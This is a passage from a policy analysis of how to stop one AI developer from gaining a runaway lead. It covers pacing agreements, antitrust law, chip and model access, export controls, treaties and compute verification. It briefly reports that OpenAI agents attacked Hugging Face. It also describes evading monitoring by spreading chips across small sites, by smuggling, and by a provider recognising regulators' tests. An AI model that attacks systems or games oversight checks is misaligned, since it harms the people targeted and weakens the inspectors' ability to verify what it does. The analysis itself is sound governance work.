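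An agreement that slows only its members helps every developer outside it. In the same example, if the members stopped completely while an outsider at half their level kept copying and doing its own research, the outsider would catch up in about five months and then take the lead. An outsider that could only copy would never overtake them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a long pause without Meta might make Meta the new leader.

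In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise makes the proposal easier for leading companies to accept. But someone worried about a supercompetitor would welcome some catching up by rivals, and an agreement that fully kept the promise would leave a potential supercompetitor as far ahead as before.

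Members also need to know that the others have slowed down. If one secretly continued at the leader's rate while the rest stood still, it would double its capability in less than three months, so a quarterly inspection might come too late. Amodei wants evaluators working inside each company to check this, but their access so far is limited.

An agreement could end on a fixed date, when models pass agreed tests, when a law replaces it, or when a developer outside the agreement gets too close to catching up. A fixed date is the simplest option, but a rich member could spend the pause buying chips and use them all on the day it ended. To prevent this, the members would also need a limit on how fast they could restart.

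### Pauses by single companies

A company can also slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's announcement of the delay.

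If the leader in the example stopped all research for six weeks, the follower would rise from 50% to about 66% of the leader's level. Half of that gain would disappear about two months after the leader resumed. Delaying a single stage of training would narrow the gap less, since the leader's other research could continue. A pause by a follower would increase the lead.

Supporters of a joint slowdown argue that no developer can do much more than this alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, yet still do better by racing, whatever the others choose. Anthropic's delay suggests that a strong company can withstand a delay of some weeks, but a year-long pause would be much harder to sustain.

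### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

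Amodei's September essay went further by calling for a slowdown now, which he says would not mean halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments.

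Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix unsafe models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about harm to customers, but it is weaker for harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

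President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, though, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and none of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

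### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

A company that slows down on its own breaks no competition law. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see an agreement to slow down as a promise to limit output. Holland & Knight explains that courts automatically condemn an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge most other collaborations by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private suit can owe the plaintiffs three times their losses, and executives who agree with competitors to restrict output can go to prison.

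Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids were dangerous. It held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that competitors could not overrule that choice just because they thought competition was harmful in their own profession.

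Amodei's argument that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety is uncomfortably close to the engineers', because it treats competition itself as part of the danger. However, the court did not outlaw all cooperation on safety. Developers could test models together, for example, and if the tests required a short delay, it might be lawful as a side effect of a useful project. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine of "ancillary restraints" protects agreements that prevent catastrophes. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, and that they should have emphasised shared safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

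His advice makes legal sense but would do little to reduce a lead. A court would probably accept a delay in releasing an untested model more readily than a cap on research inside the company. But in the table above, delaying releases widens the gap, while capping research closes it.

Developers could also be fined for agreeing to limit their safety precautions. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed not to clean their exhaust beyond what the law required. A pacing agreement should therefore set minimum precautions and leave each member free to take more.

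Agreements to slow down already carry legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even executives who decide separately to slow down may create evidence of an agreement by responding to one another in public.

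### Lawful routes

The safest route is a statute. Congress could limit the pace of every frontier developer, so that the companies would not need an agreement. Developers may legally lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from the Sherman Act.

Two existing US laws come close to protecting agreements to slow AI development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection from antitrust claims, but it generally doesn't cover promises to restrict a member's other research, which a pacing agreement would require. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help national defence, and gives members a legal defence if someone sues them. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could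 also help AI developers coordinate a slowdown, but only under a president who wanted one.

Amodei has also asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to enable them. Having officials in the room would make it harder for companies to discuss prices or divide up customers, but it would not make the resulting agreement legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held that unofficial approval gave them no immunity. Officials could reduce the legal risk by meeting each developer separately and setting the limits themselves.

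Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched its business review programme on 8 July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter from 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, cite both events as evidence of the value and limits of such guidance. A letter also cannot stop a state or private party from suing.

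Developers have little general guidance on how antitrust law applies to such agreements. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the antitrust agencies were still working on an update in July. A 2014 policy statement approves of sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

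European law leaves more room for such agreements. Article 101(3) of the EU's founding treaty allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify, but must prove it if challenged. Safer AI could count as an improvement and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It would be harder to show that safety required a joint slowdown, or that enough competition would remain if every leading developer joined. European approval would not protect a company in an American court.

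### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei says he wants only a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. However, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

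Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulation. He worries that the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the existing leaders cooperate. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) similarly describes the evaluators as a burden that Anthropic accepts voluntarily and then asks the state to impose on competitors.

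This accusation fits some limits better than others. An audit costs a small developer about as much as a large one, so it burdens the small one more. A common speed limit holds back the leader most. Congress could therefore write an exemption that covered only limits on the most capable developers, let newcomers join on equal terms, and expired after a year or two. It could also forbid members to discuss prices or customers. Even then, the leaders would know more about one another's plans than anyone else.

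Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They want structured safety talks instead, until Washington has better leadership. Mondaq's article describes safeguards for such collaboration. Companies would define the project narrowly, share little commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Developers could then warn one another about a dangerous behaviour or a security flaw, and each would still set its own timetable. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate cooperation of this kind needs no exemption. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, says existing laws cover dangerous products.

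Such talks would spread safety methods to developers that are behind, but they do not solve the problem Axios describes, that a developer that learned of a danger would still lose ground if it alone slowed down. The critics' best answer is public regulation that applies to everyone, and Amodei largely agrees. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that the most effective way to set the pace is to regulate all American frontier companies. He also wants voluntary coordination because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He and the critics disagree mainly about what companies may do together in the meantime.

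The exemption was still under debate in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether slowdown agreements needed special protection. The Justice Department has since published guidance on AI, but it covers a different matter. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

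At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A speed limit that Congress applied equally to every frontier developer could narrow the leader's advantage without an antitrust exemption. Developers beyond the reach of American law could still continue at full speed.

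## Spreading access to chips, models and data

Governments can also help others keep up without slowing the leader. In the simple model, a follower ends up closer to the leader if it copies faster or does more research of its own. Open models give it something to copy, and chips let it do the research. This approach doesn't require rivals to agree, but a follower short of one essential input may gain little from more of another.

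### Where the bottlenecks are

Most debate about concentration in AI focuses on the companies that build models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that their suppliers are much more concentrated. The paper applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, to each layer of supply, from finished models back to the minerals in chips. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

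| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
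| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

When a data source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu includes them in the market total but does not square their combined share, so the true index may be higher.

The figure for models is the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. It also measures use rather than quality, so the fact that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026 doesn't show that they are the best models.

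When Akimitsu counts the frontier models that each developer released in 2025, the index is only about 490. The index by country is much higher, and it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026 because nearly all the models came from the United States and China.

The monopolies at the bottom of the table are not supercompetitors. ASML, for example, leads in one kind of machine and needs customers for it. But when chips are scarce, a sole supplier affects which developers get them. A leading developer that reserved most of TSMC's packaging capacity could leave even a well-funded rival without chips. A government with influence over TSMC could ask it to keep some capacity for smaller buyers.

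Minerals matter because their supply could stop, not because they are expensive. A small percentage rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would add only 0.01%. But a manufacturer could not make the chip without gallium. China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

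Akimitsu argues that this concentration was created by countries, not geology. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, so governments could pay them to add gallium recovery equipment. Other bottlenecks will take longer to clear. For example, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

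### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights gives followers the most freedom. They can run the model privately and retrain it, and the publisher cannot take it back. A government could pay for open models, make publication a condition of its grants, or require the leader to publish its older models. The developer would lose sales, and anyone could remove the model's safeguards. The leader would still have its newest model and its chips.

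Chips may matter more than model weights. Suppose an open model does 80% as much useful work per chip as the leader's best model, and a follower using it has a tenth of the leader's chips. The follower can do 8% as much work as the leader. A perfect copy of the leader's model would raise this to 10%, whereas having as many chips as the leader would raise it to 80%.

Corrigan adds that publishing a model can strengthen its publisher. Outside developers build products that fit the publisher's other services, which is one reason Mark Zuckerberg gave for opening Meta's Llama models. Those developers can continue using the model they have, but they will fall behind if the publisher keeps the next one private.

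American policy could also make open models harder to get. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear the United States will ban their open models. Such a ban might protect users from hidden flaws, but it would also take popular models away from smaller American companies and spare the leading developers some competition.

### Public computing and state-backed developers

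Few companies can build their own data centres on the scale that frontier AI requires. Meta spent about $27 billion on them in 2024, according to Corrigan. Public computing facilities lend or rent chips to universities and start-ups that would otherwise depend on a large cloud company. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and the European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

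Even 100,000 chips, divided equally among fifty developers, would give each only 2,000. That is useful for testing safety methods or adapting an open model to medicine, but too few to keep up with a frontier developer. A government that wanted a real rival to the leader would have to give most of the chips to one or two projects, and might choose badly. It would also have to replace the chips every few years, probably by buying more from Nvidia.

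A state can also back a developer that trains its own models. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model, although it was well below the frontier. Such a project gives a country a model that no foreign company can withdraw, and experts who can check the leader's claims about its own models.

Matching the leader would be expensive. If training costs keep growing threefold a year, a state that spent an estimated $480 million to match Grok 4 would have to spend about $13 billion per model three years later. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the state could instead match each model a year late for about a third of the cost. It would always be behind, but it might have a model good enough to run its hospitals and tax offices in an emergency. If the state did catch up, it could become a supercompetitor itself.

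### Access without control

A follower may not need its own model if it can buy access to the leader's on equal terms. A law could require the leader to offer the same model, price and speed to every customer and to its own product teams. Cotra proposes one version of this, in which companies would sell any model they use internally. Followers would get frontier capability without paying to train it. The leader would earn less from building the best model, and a regulator would have to set the terms, as with court-ordered access. The leader would still control the weights and could turn the service off.

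Companies have already used this kind of control, as in OpenAI's dispute with Cursor. Corrigan gives an earlier example from search, in which Microsoft raised the price of its Bing search data soon after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a rival that used the data, was about to release its own AI search product.

A provider could also quietly sell its rivals a slightly worse model. If the full model succeeded at 80% of tasks and the rivals' version at 75%, a regulator would need to test each on about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rivals' version succeeded at only 50%, about forty tasks each would be enough. The provider might also recognise the tests and use the full model to answer them.

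A provider may openly keep the best version for itself, sometimes for good reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. A rule on equal access would have to specify whether customers get the same access as each other or the same access as the developer's own staff, since only the latter would prevent a hidden lead.

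Contracts can reduce a customer's dependence on a provider. The provider could promise six months' notice before withdrawing a model, or deposit the weights with a third party that would release them to customers if the provider broke the contract. Software companies already deposit their code in a similar way. Depositing a frontier model's weights, though, would create one more place from which someone could steal them.

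### Bargaining over data

Developers also need information from people who have little power over them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should bargain over it collectively. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The profit then goes to whoever can collect and process the most information, and people who produce new information have less reason to continue. In the extreme case, one or a few organisations would end up with most of the money, information and market power.

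Their remedy is a trusted organisation that negotiates for a large group, much as a union does. It could ask for payment, for reports on how developers use the data, or for limits on what they build with it. Members would also have to stop developers from collecting the same material without permission. Researchers would help by developing better ways to estimate how much a given dataset improves a model.

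Competition law is also an obstacle, because independent sellers who set a price together may be an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want competition authorities to create a "safe harbor" for such groups. They doubt that open models would be enough without bargaining, because the best closed models may stay ahead and making money from an open model can take a lot of capital.

Bargaining by data suppliers does not automatically help a follower, since the follower might have to pay too. A flat fee of $100 million is 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $200 million. A 2% royalty on revenue would take the same share from each. Data suppliers could also give small developers better terms, or refuse exclusive deals with the leader.

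The leader would keep what it had learned from earlier data, and it might need less human data in future. Corrigan notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model partly on synthetic (AI-generated) data, though it is unclear how far such data can replace human data. Data suppliers probably have the most power when they hold information that developers cannot generate, such as today's news or new laboratory results.

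### Export controls

Export controls reduce access to chips, at least for the countries they target. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes repeated changes to the American rules on chip exports to China. The rules began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later, partly to stop Nvidia from designing chips that fell just below the limits. In January 2025 President Biden extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule.

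In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places two generations behind the company's leading chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. One condition is that shipments to China may not exceed half the number that American customers receive for use in the United States. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of these chips.

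By the end of May 2026, Washington had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters. But Beijing restricts imports because it wants companies to use Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s but did not explain why.

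Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, but an American rule restricted this from 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

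The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese developer might still rent 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres. It could use those 14,000 chips to answer customers' questions, but would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated before the new rule that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If China's compute were doubling every year, losing all the rented chips would set China back about five months.

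Smuggling weakens the controls further. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes about six American prosecutions, including one involving $510 million worth of servers. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* covers a less clear case, in which a Singapore company had contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware and some of the contracts involved a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The documents do not show who used the chips or that any went to China.

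Chinese open models are only months behind the frontier, but they may still depend on American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If he is right, these models show that companies can evade the export controls, not that they can do without the chips. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* say that Chinese chips still give slower results and use more power.

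Export controls on chips could make a supercompetitor more or less likely, depending on who would lead without them. They make a Chinese supercompetitor less likely but an American one more likely, because they hold back the only country besides the United States that produces many frontier models. The chips that China cannot buy may help smaller American developers catch up, unless the leading developer buys them all.

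The November rule also favours American companies abroad. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States if monthly reports are filed. A Malaysian cloud company therefore faces an obstacle that Amazon does not. Export controls may eventually weaken Nvidia's position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that they encourage China to develop competing chips. If those chips became good enough, the gap in chipmaking would narrow, and followers elsewhere might have a second supplier.

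### The danger of wider access

The main objection to wider access is that it also helps people who want to do harm. A model that helps a small company find flaws in its software can help a criminal find them too. The leader might misuse its power, but a government can watch a single organisation, whereas it cannot find every copy of dangerous weights once a developer has published them.

However, preventing a supercompetitor doesn't require giving the best models to everyone. Going from one developer to twenty equal ones lowers the concentration index from 10,000 to 500. Going from twenty to ten thousand lowers it by only another 499. The danger of misuse grows differently. If each group with access has an independent chance $p$ of using the model for a mass attack in a given year, the chance that at least one of $n$ groups does so is

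$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000, this is about 0.02% for twenty groups and 9.5% for ten thousand. The value of $p$ is invented, but on these assumptions a few well-chosen rivals bring most of the benefit with little of the danger.

The risk of theft adds up even with only twenty holders. If each has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%. A limited release could then become a public one. Selling access through the developer's own servers avoids this problem, but gives the followers less control.

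Tiered access applies the same idea to customers. Anyone could use the ordinary model, but only approved companies, researchers and public bodies could use its more dangerous abilities. This would work only if providers knew who was using the model, and chip sellers have had similar trouble tracking users when customers resell or rent out their chips. A leader that approved customers itself could exclude its most serious rivals and claim safety as the reason, so an independent body should decide or at least hear appeals.

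Developers can also give defenders access to a model first, as with Claude Mythos Preview. This works best in cybersecurity, because one company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers. It works less well in biology, where a vaccine may take months to make and distribute. Even in cybersecurity, a hospital with old equipment may not install the fix in time.

Delaying a model's release gives defenders more time, but the same delay leaves followers further behind as progress speeds up. If a leader's capability grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, a model it publishes after six months has 78% of the leader's current capability. At a rate of 3, it has only 22%. Defenders may still need the full six months, because faster AI research does not make hospitals install software fixes any faster.

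Experiments could help settle how long the delay should be and which models need one. Researchers could ask people without special training to attempt harmless versions of the steps in a dangerous task, giving some an open model and others only a search engine. If the two groups did equally well, the case for publishing that model would be stronger. A large difference would favour restrictions, as would a rise in successful attacks soon after similar models became public. Researchers could also count how many serious flaws defenders fixed during a head start, before a comparable open model appeared.

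The benefit of releasing weights also needs testing. If followers that receive open weights stay as far behind as before because they lack chips, publishing the weights adds danger without preventing a supercompetitor, and the money would be better spent on public computing. If they quickly narrow the gap, the case for release is stronger. A government cannot recall published weights, so where the evidence is unclear, it can start with a few approved users and add more later. But waiting is also risky if the research feedback loop is already widening the lead, because access that arrives a year late may no longer be enough for followers to catch up.

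## International agreements and deterrence between states

A country that slows its leading developer may let a foreign one take the lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

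Breaking up an American company or capping its research does not affect a rival in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi. Export controls do affect foreign rivals, but they become ineffective once the other country can make good chips itself. States can also restrain one another by agreeing on limits or by threatening to attack whoever gets too far ahead.

### What an agreement could control

| Design | What it controls | Who decides | What follows a breach |
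|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training (draft by Scher and colleagues) | Training runs, chips and some research | A council led by the US and China | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Inspection agency (nuclear model) | Declared material and sites | A board of member states | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Joint project (CERN model) | One shared laboratory | Member states, with one vote each | Loss of membership |
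| Joint project (Intelsat model) | One shared business | Members, who vote by investment | Suspension or loss of membership |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

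The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Better training methods would soon make that limit too loose. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, two chips could do after two years what 16 can do now, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would lift the limits only after researchers had built up a record of solving safety problems over several years, which could take decades.

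A halt like this would stop a lead from growing, but the leader would keep the best existing model and the most chips, and could still use them to win customers in one industry after another. The draft mainly controls training, which makes sense only while existing models can't do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do so, an agreement would also have to control how people run them. About a year later, METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research, so a cap on training alone might no longer be enough.

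*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. That year the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also supported an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

States without nuclear weapons can use nuclear technology, but they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count, seal and film the material to check that none is missing. They try to detect a loss before the state could build a bomb, which they assume takes 8 kilograms of plutonium. An AI agency could count chips in a similar way and let states keep building models under agreed conditions.

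Punishment is the weak point of this design. If the IAEA's board finds a breach, it reports the state to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to produce a supercompetitor, could therefore veto their own punishment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't require those five states to accept inspections, and an AI treaty with the same exemption would be nearly useless against a supercompetitor.

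Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have a mixed record. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments expected in the 1960s.

States could instead build frontier AI together. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI project could copy the voting rule, but publishing its models would spread their dangerous abilities. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide communications satellite system, gave countries votes in proportion to their investment. The American share was 61% when the organisation began in 1964, and a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. Will MacAskill and Rose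 Hadshar discuss this precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States might accept such an arrangement more readily than an equal partnership, and other countries would still have some influence.

A joint project could itself become the supercompetitor. If its members closed their own frontier projects and pooled their chips, it would have no rival and could enter every industry with AI that nobody else had. Its voting rules would then matter a great deal. If four members held 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes, the largest would need only one ally for a majority, while the other three would all have to agree to outvote it.

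Several rules could make a joint project safer. Every member could receive the same model on the same day, and the charter could forbid the project from selling anything except AI. Members could encrypt the weights so that nobody could run the model without keys from at least three of them. They could also keep the right to leave with a copy of the model, though this would add some risk of theft.

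*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if states make them before AI sets off very rapid technological progress. While several countries might still win, each has a reason to insure itself against losing, but a country already far ahead has much less reason to join.

### Checking that states comply

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them, so a chip registry is the natural starting point for an international agreement. Each chip would get an entry when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. Manufacturers already keep sales records, and export licences add some information about foreign buyers, but no registry covers the whole world.

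The chips already in use are harder to trace. If a registry missed 1% of ten million chips, 100,000 would be unaccounted for. Suppose each did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, about half an H100's top rated speed for low-precision arithmetic. Together they could finish a run of $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in under three hours.

Location checks could show whether a registered chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply returns within four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up. Nvidia has built software of this kind for customers who want to track their own chips. A treaty would need stronger safeguards, because an owner might extract the key or disconnect the chip.

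Inspectors would also visit data centres to count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and measure electricity use. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, but no international agency does it for AI. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden training run uses a fraction $f$ of a site's chips, a random check of $n$ chips finds at least one of them with probability

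$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a training run uses 1% of the chips at a large site, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding it. If it uses 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that inspectors can tell what a chip has been doing, which is the hardest part.

Records of computation are meant to let inspectors check how a model was trained. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors its data and some intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors would then repeat a short stretch of the training and check that the fingerprints matched. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but for frontier data centres it is still a prototype. Reinforcement learning makes verification harder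 because a model trained this way spends much of its time answering questions, as it does when serving customers.

Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites using the satellites, intercepted messages and informants they already have. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, which is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. A site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide because it would need about 140 megawatts of electricity, if each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts.

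A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a factory, and could complete a forbidden run in 12 days. MIRI's draft also allows unmonitored 16-chip sites, which are a smaller loophole. One of them would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, but a hundred linked over the internet could do it in two weeks, even if slow connections wasted half their time. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents with about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so linking distant sites is already practical.

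These small sites could break a treaty without producing a supercompetitor. At today's efficiency, the 1,000-chip site would need about three years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which California's law applies. Secret improvements in training methods would make such a site much more dangerous.

### When cheating pays

No system would catch every breach, so a state might weigh the odds. Suppose that it gains $G$ if it cheats without detection and loses $L$ if others detect it. If the chance of detection is $p$, the expected value of cheating is

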